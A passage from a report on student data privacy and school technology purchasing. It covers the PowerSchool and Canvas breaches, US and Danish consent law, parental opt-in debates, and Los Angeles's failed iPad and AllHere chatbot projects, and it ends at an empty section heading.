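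Illuminate Education sold schools software that held pupils' records. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company's security failures had led to a breach in which pupils' data was stolen, and ordered it to improve security and limit data retention (GovTech, *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention*, 2026). The order came more than four years after the breach, by which time many of the older pupils would have left school.

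The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025) on the PowerSchool breach describes how an intruder used a subcontractor's login to enter the company's customer support portal. From there, the intruder could reach the separate databases of many school boards, and ran a script that copied their student and staff tables. PowerSchool discovered the theft on December 28, 2024, when it received a ransom demand.

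The hacker's figure of 60 million students is somewhat doubtful, because PowerSchool's website advertised about the same number of total users and the hacker may have claimed all of them. The Canadian total of 5.2 million is much more reliable, but it excludes the Americans affected, so the worldwide total is certainly higher.

PowerSchool paid the ransom and says the hackers showed it a video of the data being deleted. In May 2025, several school boards, including Toronto and Peel, received new demands over the same data. A 19-year-old student pleaded guilty and got four years in prison. By November 2025 there was no evidence that anyone had published or sold the data, but the Ontario commissioner advises schools to assume that the thieves still have it.

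Canvas is a platform that schools and universities use to set coursework and send messages. *A Cyberattack on Canvas Could Cause Lasting Aftershocks for Schools* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reports that Instructure, which owns Canvas, discovered a breach on April 29, 2026. A group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility. On May 6, Instructure said it believed it had contained the problem. The next day, users found a ransom note in place of the login page, and Instructure took Canvas offline and posted a notice about "scheduled maintenance".

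ShinyHunters claimed to have several billion private messages. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Instructure confirmed that the stolen data included messages but did not confirm how many, and said it had found no sign that the thieves took more sensitive details such as passwords or dates of birth. That is only partly reassuring, because a message can contain almost anything, including why a pupil has missed a month of school.

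These incidents have continued. In October 2026, Blume, Khouri and Kaleem (2026) reported in *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* that hackers had targeted ETS, which manages California's testing. The victims had taken tests that the state requires.

inBloom had no known breach and lost all its state partners, whereas PowerSchool had a huge one and kept winning business. Haimson (2026), in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again it has little...*, wrote that New York City's education panel had just extended a PowerSchool contract for recording staff absences. Haimson also reported that the company had recently settled a privacy lawsuit for $17.25 million. Schools depend on PowerSchool for everyday work and would find it hard to replace. An AI tutor is usually an extra, as inBloom was, so its vendor shouldn't expect the same patience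 from parents.

### How one login exposed millions of records

PowerSchool gave each Ontario school board a separate database, but the support portal connected to all of them. Many boards had left their remote maintenance setting "always on", so one person's login was enough to reach a large number of databases. The boards could instead have opened the connection only when they needed a repair.

The portal also didn't require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. With it, a stolen password alone would not have been enough to log in. PowerSchool said the portal was old and wasn't designed to support it. Many of the boards' contracts required the boards' own users to log in this way where possible, but apparently didn't require this of PowerSchool's staff.

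Someone had used the same stolen login to enter the portal in August and September 2024, months before the theft. PowerSchool did not catch this in time, partly because it kept its access logs for only a limited period. It should have kept those logs longer and deleted pupils' records sooner, since some were decades old.

Peel's records went back to 1965 and Toronto's to 1985. Someone who started school in Peel in 1965 would have been about 65 when hackers took the records. Many boards admitted that they had no use for much of the information once a pupil had left. In Newfoundland and Labrador, where records went back to 1995, the hackers also took 244,917 pupils' health plan numbers. OIPC Newfoundland and Labrador's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026) concludes that the education department had no legal authority to collect or keep those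 numbers.

PowerSchool told schools about the data theft on January 7, 2025, ten days after discovering it, even though some contracts required notice within 24, 48 or 72 hours of confirming a breach. Instructure says it notified affected organisations on May 6, a week after discovering its own breach. Companies need some time to work out what happened, but families can't watch for scams if they don't know their details were stolen.

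### What an AI tutor adds

Information reached inBloom's "foster parent" field only when a school administrator entered it, but a pupil can tell an AI tutor the same thing without being asked, perhaps while explaining why their homework isn't done. This makes a tutor's records harder to limit in advance than a table of grades. Even if a vendor decides not to ask about health, family or immigration status, children can still type about them.

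The logs also show how a pupil thinks. A grade of 55% shows that a child is struggling with fractions, but forty conversations could also show which mistakes the child keeps making, how quickly they give up and what they say about themselves when they do. A good tutor needs some of this information, but it could embarrass the child for years if it were stolen along with their name.

Pupils in the Tennessee trial told Khanmigo very little. But vendors are trying hard to get pupils to say more, and if they succeed, the logs will be more useful for teaching and more sensitive.

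The model provider and the vendor's other suppliers may hold copies too. If a district tells the vendor to delete a child's history, that request has to reach every other firm with a copy. Each firm also has its own staff and contractors with logins, and the intruder got into PowerSchool through a subcontractor's login. A former employee of AllHere, which built a chatbot for Los Angeles schools, alleged that it had shared pupils' details with outside companies unnecessarily.

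A vendor that never deletes pupils' conversations is probably a bigger risk than a model provider that deletes text after 30 days. The vendor would have twelve years of a pupil's conversations by the time the pupil finished school, while the provider would hold at most about a month of them at a time.

Voice recordings raise a harder problem. Amira, an AI reading tutor, listens to children read aloud and helps when they stumble, so it has to process their voices. The dispute is over what a company may do with the recordings after the lesson. There is a good argument for keeping some, because speech recognition software tends to make more mistakes with young children than with adults. Recordings of real pupils, including those with strong accents or speech difficulties, could help it judge their reading more fairly.

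But the child in the recording may have learned to read long before the improved version arrives. Parents can fairly ask why their child should supply recordings for a product the company will sell to other schools. A voice can also identify a person, and a child can't change it like a stolen password. A vendor could score the reading, save the score and delete the audio the same day. If it wanted recordings for research, it could ask some families for them separately and accept that many would refuse.

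### Matching safeguards to failures

Collecting less would have helped most with inBloom's 400 fields and Newfoundland's health numbers, because data that a school never gathered can't be stolen from it. An AI tutor can usually teach fractions without a pupil's surname, address or disability record, and the vendor can label each pupil with a random code that only the district can match to a name. These measures protect the conversations themselves less, since pupils may still identify themselves in what they write.

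**Deletion dates** limit how many old records can be stolen. If Peel had deleted its files within a few years of pupils leaving, the thieves would have found nothing from 1965. Few of the Ontario boards had put a deletion schedule in their contracts. For tutoring logs, a district could reasonably set a date soon after the end of the school year, and the contract should cover backups and the model provider's copies. Deleting conversations immediately would be safer, but then parents and teachers couldn't check them for harmful advice.

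A ban on training with pupils' data addresses parents' fear about inBloom, that companies would use children's records to build and sell products. It also avoids having to remove a child's words from a model that has already learned from them, which is very hard. But it does almost nothing to prevent theft, because a vendor that never trains on pupils' conversations can still keep them all behind a single password. A district that is promised such a ban should also ask how the vendor stores the conversations.

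None of these three measures fixes weak logins or slow breach reporting. Multi-factor authentication for the vendor's staff and contractors would have made the PowerSchool theft much harder, as would support access that switches off after each repair. Deadlines for reporting a breach are worth having, but PowerSchool missed the ones it had agreed to, so they probably need a financial penalty.

Someone also has to check that companies keep to their contracts. The Newfoundland commissioner found that the main problem was PowerSchool's failure to do what it had promised, and that the education department had no adequate way of noticing. Most districts would struggle to inspect a large software company's security. The Ontario and Alberta commissioners ask their provincial governments to provide technical help and to use their buying power to strengthen schools' position in negotiations (OIPC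 Alberta, *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*, 2025). A company would find it harder to ignore a request for a security audit from a whole province than from one small board.

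## Who can agree to a child's use of a school's software?

Parents couldn't keep their children's records out of inBloom because American law mostly lets schools decide for them. A school can usually agree to a child's use of software without asking the parents, provided the vendor uses the child's data only for the school's purposes. Recent court rulings have somewhat limited that power, and a few states have started to give parents a say. But a right to refuse doesn't help much if the child then has nothing useful to do in class.

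### How a school consents without asking

To get around FERPA's requirement for a parent's written consent, schools use the "school official" exception, which was meant for staff who need records to do their jobs. The Department of Education's regulations let a district treat an outside company as a school official on three conditions. The company must do work the school would otherwise give its own employees. The district must keep direct control over how the company uses and stores the records. The company may use the records only for the purpose it received them for, and generally can't pass them on.

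Under FERPA, the US student privacy law, a district must tell parents each year whom it counts as a school official. If that includes an AI tutor's vendor, the district can send the vendor class lists and test scores without parents' consent. The district must keep "direct control" over how the vendor uses these records, but this usually means a clause in a contract, and few districts can check what happens on a vendor's servers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that parents can't sue over a violation, so they can only complain to the Department of Education. The department's main sanction is to cut off a school's federal money, which would hurt the pupils more than the vendor.

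COPPA covers what a company collects online from a child under 13, including anything the child types to an AI tutor. It applies to the company, not the school's staff, as the consultant Linnette Attai explained in a webinar covered by K-12 Dive. In 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that when a school authorises a company to collect children's information, the company can presume that the school has the parents' consent. Later FTC guidance limits this to data that the company uses for an educational purpose and for no other commercial purpose.

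Under that guidance, a vendor can use a child's wrong answer to choose the next problem, but not to advertise shoes to the family. It is less clear whether the vendor can use the answer to improve a product it sells to other schools. COPPA doesn't apply to 15-year-olds, so only FERPA and state law protect their conversations with an AI tutor. Neither COPPA nor FERPA requires anyone to check whether the software helps students learn.

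### What the 2025 rule changed

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) took effect on June 23, 2025, and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it. It adds biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, to the information that COPPA protects. Companies can't keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written policy on when they delete it. They also need a separate consent before disclosing a child's information to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC wrote in its commentary that disclosing the information to train AI is not integral to the service. A vendor that wants to pass children's chats to a model provider for training therefore can't just include the request in a general consent form.

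The FTC had also planned to write school consent into the rule. Its 2024 proposal would have defined a "school-authorized education purpose" and, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, required contracts that put schools in control of the data. The FTC dropped these parts because the Department of Education had said it would revise the FERPA regulations, which might then have conflicted with the FTC's rule. PIPC called this "a flimsy excuse" in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*.

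The department does not appear to have issued its revision. The FTC says it will keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance, so school consent still depends on a presumption from 1999, when few pupils had their own computer.

### Edmodo and the limits of school consent

A school's authorisation doesn't cover the use of children's data for advertising, as the FTC's case against Edmodo shows. Edmodo ran a website where teachers posted assignments and held class discussions, and its free version carried adverts. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had collected details such as names, email addresses and dates of birth from children under 13, and had used children's data to provide adverts. Edmodo needed consent from the parents themselves for that use.

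Edmodo had also relied on schools and teachers to get consent, without giving them enough information to do it properly. The settlement banned the company from requiring children to provide more data than an activity reasonably needs. It included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay. The company had already closed its American service in 2022.

Edmodo settled, so no court tested the FTC's reading of the law. The case still matters for AI tutors because each conversation costs the vendor money, and that money has to come from somewhere when the product is free. A district that accepts a free tutor should therefore find out who is paying for it.

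### What the courts have decided

IXL sells practice software for mathematics and other subjects. Three mothers in Kansas sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had collected and made money from their families' data without consent. IXL wanted the dispute to go to arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. The mothers hadn't signed IXL's terms, but their school districts had accepted them, and IXL argued that the districts had acted as the parents' agents, with the legal power to sign for them.

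In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. Under IXL's terms, a school promised that it had authority to consent to data collection for parents. But nobody becomes another person's agent just by claiming to be one, and the promise covered only data collection, not arbitration. The FTC had argued in a brief supporting the parents that COPPA does not bind them to a vendor's arbitration terms.

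The mothers could still lose on a different point. Their complaint indicated that their children kept using IXL after the mothers had learned of its terms, and under California law, someone who knowingly and voluntarily accepts a benefit also accepts the obligations that come with it. The lower court had thought this couldn't be voluntary, because children have to go to school. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because Kansas requires children to attend school but doesn't require them to use IXL. It said the mothers must prove that they couldn't avoid it, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider this.

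The alternatives a school offers to its software could therefore affect a parent's legal position. If a child could easily have done the same work on paper, a parent who knew the terms and let the child keep using the software will find it harder to deny having accepted them. An opt-out might then help the vendor in court. But the ruling is not binding precedent, and it did not decide whether a school can consent to data collection.

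A suit led by Emily Cherkin, a Seattle mother and former teacher, comes closer to that question. It accuses PowerSchool of selling pupils' data to more than 100 partners, according to ParentMap's *Seattle Mom Sues PowerSchool Over Student Data Privacy in Schoology, Naviance Platforms* (2026). PowerSchool argued that pupils couldn't reasonably expect their records to stay private because federal law lets schools share them with contractors. Judge James Donato disagreed, finding that pupils can reasonably expect companies to use their information for "bona fide educational purposes", Local News Matters reported.

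Donato let the privacy claims go ahead in March 2025 and dismissed three others, which the plaintiffs could amend. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so Donato has not found that PowerSchool sold anything. The company calls the claims unfounded and says it only processes data on behalf of schools. Hagens Berman, which represents the plaintiffs, lists the case as active on its *PowerSchool Data Privacy* page.

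Other families' lawsuits have had mixed results. In Chicago, a pupil and parent sued over Naviance, PowerSchool's program for planning college applications, and a judge let most of their claims proceed in August 2025. Konnath (2026), in *PowerSchool, Chicago Schools Reach $17M Student Data Deal*, reported that the company and the city's school board agreed to settle in February 2026. The board was also a defendant, so a district can be sued over a vendor's conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California dismissed a similar suit against Renaissance Learning that same month because the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded their claims.

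### Denmark's Chromebook orders

Danish schools don't rely on consent for pupils' use of software. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets a public body handle personal data without consent if it needs the data for a task the law gives it. Danish municipalities run the public schools and choose teaching materials, so the legal question is whether each use of a pupil's data is necessary for that job.

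The case that tested this began in 2019, when a father complained to the Danish Data Protection Agency after finding his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids' data on school laptops* (2024). In July 2022 the agency banned Helsingør, the family's municipality, from handling pupils' data with Google's Chromebooks and Workspace programs. It suspended the ban in September, once Helsingør had begun to identify the problems. It then ordered Helsingør and 52 other municipalities to work out what data went to Google and why.

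Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), the agency's next order, allowed municipalities to share pupils' data with Google to deliver the service and keep it secure and reliable, but not to improve Google's products more generally, measure its browser's performance or develop new features. The order gave them three ways to comply: stop the flow of data, get Google to stop using it for the prohibited purposes, or persuade parliament to pass a clear enough law.

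In June 2024 Google gave way and promised not to use pupils' data for the disputed purposes, and the agency approved the arrangement with a few points outstanding, according to DKNYT's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning*. One was how Google's subcontractors outside the EU handled the data. In January 2026 the agency issued "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities, partly over this issue. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, reports the agency's view that the municipalities could have avoided the affair by checking the products before buying them. An AI tutor's vendor may also use a dozen other companies, and a Danish school would have to account for each one that handles pupils' data.

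The Danish approach got a better result than individual consent could have. If the father had refused permission, he would have protected one boy, whereas the agency made Google change what it did with data from pupils across 53 municipalities. But the process was very slow. The boy would have been about 15 by the 2026 decision, and schools could keep using the software throughout, apart from the short ban in Helsingør.

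### Summit Learning and the cost of refusing

Parents objected to Summit Learning's teaching as well as its use of pupils' data. Summit Public Schools, a charter school network in California, built the platform with Facebook engineers and offered it to schools for free. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative later backed it. Pupils worked through lessons and tests on laptops at their own pace, did projects and met a teacher for mentoring. Summit at first required schools to get parents' consent for the use of pupils' data, but from 2017 it let schools authorise this themselves.

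In April 2019, Nellie Bowles reported in The New York Times that two Kansas towns, Wellington and McPherson, had turned against the program. Parents complained that their children spent too long on screens and came home with headaches. Pupils held a sit-in in Wellington and walked out of class in McPherson. In a survey of McPherson middle-school parents, 77% of those who answered said they would rather their child not be in a Summit classroom. Parents who object may be more likely to answer such a survey, but 77% is still very high.

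These parents couldn't simply ask for alternative work, because the school taught its main subjects through Summit. Some took their children out of the school, but in a small town that may mean a long drive, private fees or home schooling. Cheshire, Connecticut, ended the program in 2017 after protests. In 2018, pupils at a Brooklyn high school walked out, and the school then dropped Summit for its two oldest year groups.

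Some teachers and pupils liked Summit, and its leaders argued that opponents simply preferred schools as they were. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer the complaint that families had no choice. An AI tutor that helps with practice problems is much easier to refuse, because the class can carry on without it. If a school builds the whole lesson around the tutor, the school will have the same problem as Summit.

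### Notice, opt-out and opt-in

States have considered three main ways to involve parents. A school can tell them what software it uses, let them refuse it, or wait for their agreement before their child uses it.

| Measure | What parents get | If a parent doesn't reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA's annual notice | Information on who counts as a school official | The child uses the software | In force |
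| Oklahoma's S.B. 1734 | A yearly list of AI tools and a right to opt out | The child uses the AI | In force since July 2026 |
| Florida's S.B. 482 | Notice before the child gets a login, and a right to opt out | The child uses the AI | Died in the House, March 2026 |
| Florida's State Board of Education rules | A choice to opt in | The child does not use the AI directly | Adopted September 2026, to apply by 2027 |
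| South Carolina's H. 5253 | A yearly list of AI tools and a written opt-in | The child does not use the AI | No action after it went to committee |

Notifying parents is the easiest option for schools, but it gives parents no power unless they complain. The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) requires districts to tell parents each year which AI tools they use, who supplies them, what data the tools collect, how widely they share it and what each tool is for. It also lets parents opt a child out in writing at any time, and schools can't penalise the child academically or withhold core teaching as a result.

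That is weaker than a right to equivalent work, because Oklahoma's law would seem to allow a school to teach a child the core lesson and then leave them with nothing to do while classmates practise with an AI tutor. The law also requires a member of staff to review AI output before the school uses it in teaching or feedback. If officials read this literally, it would rule out a tutor that replies directly to the pupil, whatever the parents want.

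Florida's bill dealt with the alternative more directly, and would have required public schools to offer a comparable activity that let the pupil meet the same academic requirements without penalty, according to Rumberger | Kirk's *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*. Before sixth grade, pupils could have used AI tools only if staff directed and supervised them, or for language or disability support. Senator Erin Grall tried and failed to change the opt-out to an opt-in, WUSF (2026) reported. The Senate passed the bill 35 to 2, but the House never did. The Senate tried again in an April special session, and the House declined to take it up.

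Florida still adopted the opt-in, through its State Board of Education rather than the legislature. Rules the board adopted in September 2026 require parents to agree before children at public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools, according to Saunders (2026) in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*. WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how districts would put this into practice.

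South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5253* (2026) would have been stricter still, letting parents withdraw consent for a single tool or assignment and sue if a school violated their rights. It went to a House committee on February 24, 2026, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* shows no action after that. The legislature's two-year session has ended, so supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

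The bill also defined AI broadly, as any software that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, including predictive analytics. That definition would probably cover Cognitive Tutor, which predates LLMs and estimates which skills a pupil has mastered. Parents would have had to sign for much of the software that schools already use, and many would presumably have started signing without reading.

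### What happens when parents don't answer

Suppose a class has 30 pupils. The parents of 18 say yes to an AI tutor, two say no and ten never reply. With an opt-out rule, 28 pupils use the tutor, compared with 18 under an opt-in rule. Both rules exclude the two pupils whose parents said no, so the rules differ only for the ten whose parents didn't reply.

Some of those ten parents may have doubts but didn't reply. Others may work long hours, read little English or have lost the form. If the tutor helps pupils learn, an opt-in rule could exclude some of the children who most need help. But if it works like the unrestricted chatbot in the Turkish trial, which left pupils doing worse when they worked without it, those ten children are better off not using it. The case for opt-in is therefore strongest for products that have little evidence of helping pupils learn, or that collect sensitive data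 such as voice recordings.

Opt-in also makes teaching harder. With 12 of the 30 pupils outside the program, a teacher who built lessons around the AI, as teachers did in Sierra Leone, would have to plan two versions of each lesson. Schools would also find it harder to judge the results, because children whose parents return forms probably differ from the rest in other ways. A school could reduce these problems by asking at enrolment, in the family's own language, and phoning parents who don't reply, though it would need someone to make the calls.

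An opt-out rule has the opposite weakness, since it treats silence as agreement. It is defensible only if parents see the notice and a child can refuse without losing out. Florida's failed bill came closest to guaranteeing that a child who refused would not lose out. Even then, providing a comparable activity takes the teacher's time, and a child who works alone while everyone else talks to an AI tutor may feel singled out. Some parents who would like to refuse will give in for that reason.

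### Can a school judge better than a parent?

A school should be better able than a parent to judge an AI tutor. It can read the contract, find out which companies will see the data and ask for trial results, and a large district can push for changes. PIPC similarly argues that moving away from school consent would leave parents to weigh complicated risks themselves. Oklahoma's yearly disclosure must list every AI tool in the district, and a parent with three children at different schools is unlikely to research them all.

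But that only justifies school consent if the school properly assesses the software. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, inspected 50 municipalities in 2025 and called the findings alarming. Schools had adopted hundreds of digital tools without assessing them well enough, and several municipalities asked for more coordination. In Denmark, the municipalities produced a full account of the data they shared with Google, and the Danish data protection agency praised it, but they did so under orders and years after pupils had started using the laptops.

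Small American districts have few people to vet software, so many probably do less vetting. Eric Goldman, a law professor, suggests a compromise in his blog post *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?* State laws would remove the need for each parent's consent, and vendors would have to follow strict minimum practices in return. He thinks Congress would never pass such a law but some states might. It would spare small districts from negotiating privacy terms they have little power to change, but someone would still have to find out whether the software helps pupils learn.

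Parents would still need a way to object, because they notice things that officials miss. The Danish agency learned of the Chromebook problem from a father who had seen his son's name on YouTube. A district that consents on parents' behalf could publish its assessment of a product before signing the contract, so that parents can point out mistakes in time for the district to fix them.

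## How did schools come to buy products that failed?

Letting a district consent on parents' behalf makes sense only if the district examines a product carefully before signing. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest district in the United States, twice failed to do this. In 2013 it bought iPads with a curriculum that the publisher hadn't finished. Ten years later it hired a small startup to build a chatbot meant to help with almost everything. Both times, officials planned to use the product across the whole district before they knew whether it worked in a few schools.

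### An iPad for every pupil

Los Angeles planned to give an iPad to every teacher and all of its roughly 650,000 pupils. LA School Report put the cost at $1.3 billion, or about $2,000 a pupil, though that money also had to pay for wireless networks. The school board approved a contract with Apple in June 2013, and the iPads came loaded with English and mathematics lessons from the publisher Pearson. Deliveries to the first 47 schools began that August, and the district originally meant to reach the rest by the end of 2014.

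*Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014), a study by the American Institutes for Research (AIR), covers the project's first year. Its timeline shows that the district chose a tablet before settling questions that would normally come first, such as whether pupils needed keyboards. The board approved the contract in June 2013, and the district hired the project's director in July. In September, pupils at three high schools got past the web filter by deleting the software that controlled their iPads, and the district took back all the devices at those schools. In November, the board told staff to buy keyboards for pupils from third grade up, try out laptops at some high schools and hire an outside evaluator.

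Los Angeles paid for the iPads with school construction bonds. The committee that oversees the bonds allowed this but ruled that bond money couldn't pay for textbooks or teacher training. It could pay for Pearson's lessons, which came bundled with the devices. So the district had plenty of money for hardware but had to find other money for the training that might have made the hardware useful.

Emails made public in August 2014 showed that Superintendent John Deasy and his deputy had discussed the project with Apple and Pearson well before bidding opened. Deasy denied steering the contract. The district stopped buying under the contract that month, and Deasy resigned in October. An FBI investigation into how the district had awarded the contract ended without charges, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and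 Vilcarino, 2026). In 2015 the district agreed to a settlement worth about $6.4 million over Pearson's curriculum.

Officials can properly talk to vendors before asking for bids, since they have to find out what is on sale. But the request for bids may end up describing one company's product. A district can reduce this risk by keeping a record of these meetings and giving every bidder the same information.

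### What the iPads did in classrooms

AIR's observers visited 245 classrooms in May 2014, and only one was using the Pearson curriculum, EdSurge (2014) reported. Fifty-three of those classrooms were in schools outside the project, so one in 192 is a fairer figure. Pearson's app had no high-school mathematics course and was missing parts of the English course. Pearson was still designing the lessons when AIR's report came out, more than a year after the board approved the contract.

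Schools did use the iPads themselves. Observers saw them in use in 48% of classrooms in the project schools. Over a month in May and June, 82% of pupils' iPads connected to the district's network, though in high schools only 63% did. A vendor could use those figures to promote the product, but teachers most often used technology to teach the whole class at once, for example by projecting an assignment on a screen, which takes only one device. Education Week's *L.A. District Finds Use of iPad Curriculum Limited* (2014) reported that staff had been so busy handing out iPads that they paid little attention to how teachers would use them.

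The second year went somewhat better. Margolin, Heppen and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative*, found steady progress on networks, training and technical support, and no major problems at the 26 schools that let pupils take devices home. But some schools got their devices as late as January or February. At another 27 schools, teachers had iPads and pupils had none, because the district had dropped the Apple contract halfway through. Administrators told the AIR evaluators that the district had struggled to explain the programme's purpose, partly because it lacked a clear vision. The evaluators put off assessing whether pupils had learned more because the programme kept changing, so Los Angeles adds little to the evidence from Peru on whether devices raise test scores.

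### A chatbot called Ed

In February 2023, the district's new superintendent was Alberto Carvalho, and the district asked companies for bids to build a chatbot. AllHere, a Boston startup best known for text messages that encouraged pupils to attend school, won a five-year contract worth $6.2 million. Seshadri's timeline for the news site EdSource dates the contract to July 1, 2023.

Ed was more of a personal assistant than an AI tutor. It was meant to answer questions about bus times and upcoming tests, raise attendance, look after pupils' emotional development and direct them to suitable lessons. To do this, it had to draw data from dozens of separate programs, the same problem that inBloom had $100 million to solve. Young (2024), in *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?*, quotes Michael Feldstein, an education technology consultant, who guessed that this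 work might cost ten times what AllHere was being paid. Feldstein saw no evidence that the company had ever connected systems like these.

Carvalho launched the chatbot, Ed, on March 20, 2024, with the governor and the mayor present. He told a conference the next month that Ed would talk to pupils in 100 languages and "fall in love with you". The district said 55,000 pupils at 101 schools could use it immediately and everyone else would follow in the autumn. By the end of June, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had paid the company $3 million, had switched Ed off. District officials told the Los Angeles Times (2024) all the payments were appropriate for the work done, but the newspaper had trouble finding anyone who had used Ed since the launch.

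Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineer, had warned district and state officials that the chatbot broke the district's own privacy rules and left pupils' records open to hackers. The district replied that it had reviewed the platform closely and that AllHere's contract required the company to follow the rules, but by then AllHere no longer had the staff to do so.

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal agents arrested its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, on charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. According to *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the indictment alleges that she told investors in 2021 that AllHere had taken in about $3.7 million the year before, when the true figure was about $11,000. It also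 alleges that she claimed customers the company didn't have, including New York City's schools. She has pleaded not guilty. The court postponed hearings three times in 2025 so the two sides could discuss a possible resolution, and the file had shown no further activity by March 2026.

### The investigation of the superintendent

On February 25, 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters. Agents also searched the Florida home of a longtime friend of Carvalho's who had worked with AllHere as a consultant. The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days later, and he resigned on June 21. He denies any wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, according to Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). The authorities haven't said publicly what they are investigating, but Education Week (2026) reported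 that law enforcement sources tied the investigation at least partly to his dealings with a subcontractor on the chatbot deal.

The latest account is LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (August 2026). The board had been about to vote on firing Carvalho. Its letter listed more than a dozen alleged policy violations, including that he accepted $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference and attended dinners while the district was choosing a vendor. His lawyers called the letter a "political hit job" and said that earlier district inquiries into AllHere had cleared him and that the district's own investigation found no evidence he had broken federal law. LAist reported no charges against him.

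*AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) describes a calendar invitation that the reporters obtained. In it, the consultant invited AllHere's founder and several senior district staff to a meeting at headquarters on January 18, 2023, shortly before the district asked for bids. The reporters couldn't confirm that the meeting happened, and Carvalho was not among the invitees they named. He has said he had no part in choosing AllHere.

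Nobody has shown that corruption explains either purchase. The iPad inquiry ended without charges, and Smith-Griffin's indictment concerns what she allegedly told investors. Most of the problems would have occurred even if everyone in charge had been honest, and better contracts could have prevented many of them.

### Deciding what the product is for

Los Angeles had no simple way to tell whether Ed was working, because Ed was meant to do so many things. Rick Gay, who runs business services for a Texas district, told Education Week that officials should decide what would count as success before they look for a vendor. The iPad programme had the same weakness, because one of its aims, "transforming learning", was too vague for anyone to tell clearly whether it had been met.

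The remedy is to write an acceptance test into the contract. For the Pearson lessons, the test could simply have required that a teacher on a school's own network be able to open a complete course in every subject and grade the district was paying for. For an AI tutor, a district might name one job, such as helping seventh graders correct their math homework, and require that teachers who read a random sample of conversations find fewer than an agreed number of errors by the tutor.

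A long contract isn't a substitute. AllHere's contract described its services in detail, but James Wiley, an education market analyst who read it, told Young that it didn't mention some of the data the chatbot would need.

### Making the pilot count

Los Angeles tested its chatbot, Ed, with about 1,000 pupils. The next step was 55,000 pupils, followed about six months later by the entire district. That schedule left hardly any time to change the plan if the results were bad.

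A staged contract commits the district only to the first stage and sets conditions for buying the second. Because Los Angeles ordered its iPads in phases, it had spent about $61 million, less than 5% of the planned total, when it stopped using the contract. The phases were still far too big. According to Education Week (2015), AIR's evaluators wrote that Los Angeles was "past the point of starting small" but that other districts could learn from it. Rob Nelson of the University of Pennsylvania suggested to Young that schools put $10,000 into each of five projects run by teachers.

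A pilot of an AI tutor in ten classrooms is too small to measure learning, because its test results will be mostly noise. The Maine trial of ASSISTments, by comparison, used 43 schools. A strict rule about early scores could also lead a district to drop a product that, like Cognitive Tutor, helps only in its second year. A district can still use a small first stage to check whether pupils log in, whether the tutor's answers are right and whether teachers can fit it into a lesson. Those are sensible conditions for moving to a second stage, with test scores left to a longer and larger trial.

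### Checking whether the vendor will last

AllHere looked reputable, and *Time* magazine had listed it among the top education technology companies a few months before it collapsed. Evidence ratings for school software wouldn't have helped Los Angeles schools spot the risk either, because AllHere hadn't yet built Ed, its chatbot, when they agreed to buy it.

If the indictment is right, AllHere's own investors were deceived about its finances, even though they had more access to its books than a school district usually gets. So asking for accounts might not have been enough. Audited accounts would have been harder to fake than a founder's spreadsheet, and calling the districts that a company names as customers is free. It isn't known whether AllHere gave Los Angeles the same customer list that it allegedly gave investors.

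Even honest startups often fail. Jeremy Roschelle, who led the Maine trial of ASSISTments, estimated in 2024 that only about a third of new companies selling AI products to schools would exist a year later. A bigger company would probably charge more and give less attention to one district's needs, so always buying from the biggest vendor isn't an obvious answer. A district can instead write the contract to plan for the vendor going out of business.

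Los Angeles did part of this. Its contract made the data the district's exclusive property and required AllHere to delete a pupil's information on request. But deletion on request depends on someone at the company carrying it out. A better contract would require the vendor to send the district a full copy of its data every month and delete old records automatically. It could also require the vendor to leave a working copy of the software with a third party (known as escrow) and to give notice before large layoffs.

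Putting a vendor's software in escrow doesn't replace the staff who check its output. Human moderators at AllHere checked some of Ed's responses to pupils, and they stopped when the company furloughed them. If an AI tutor's safety checks depend on the vendor's staff, the contract should let the district switch the tutor off on the day those checks stop.

### Paying after delivery

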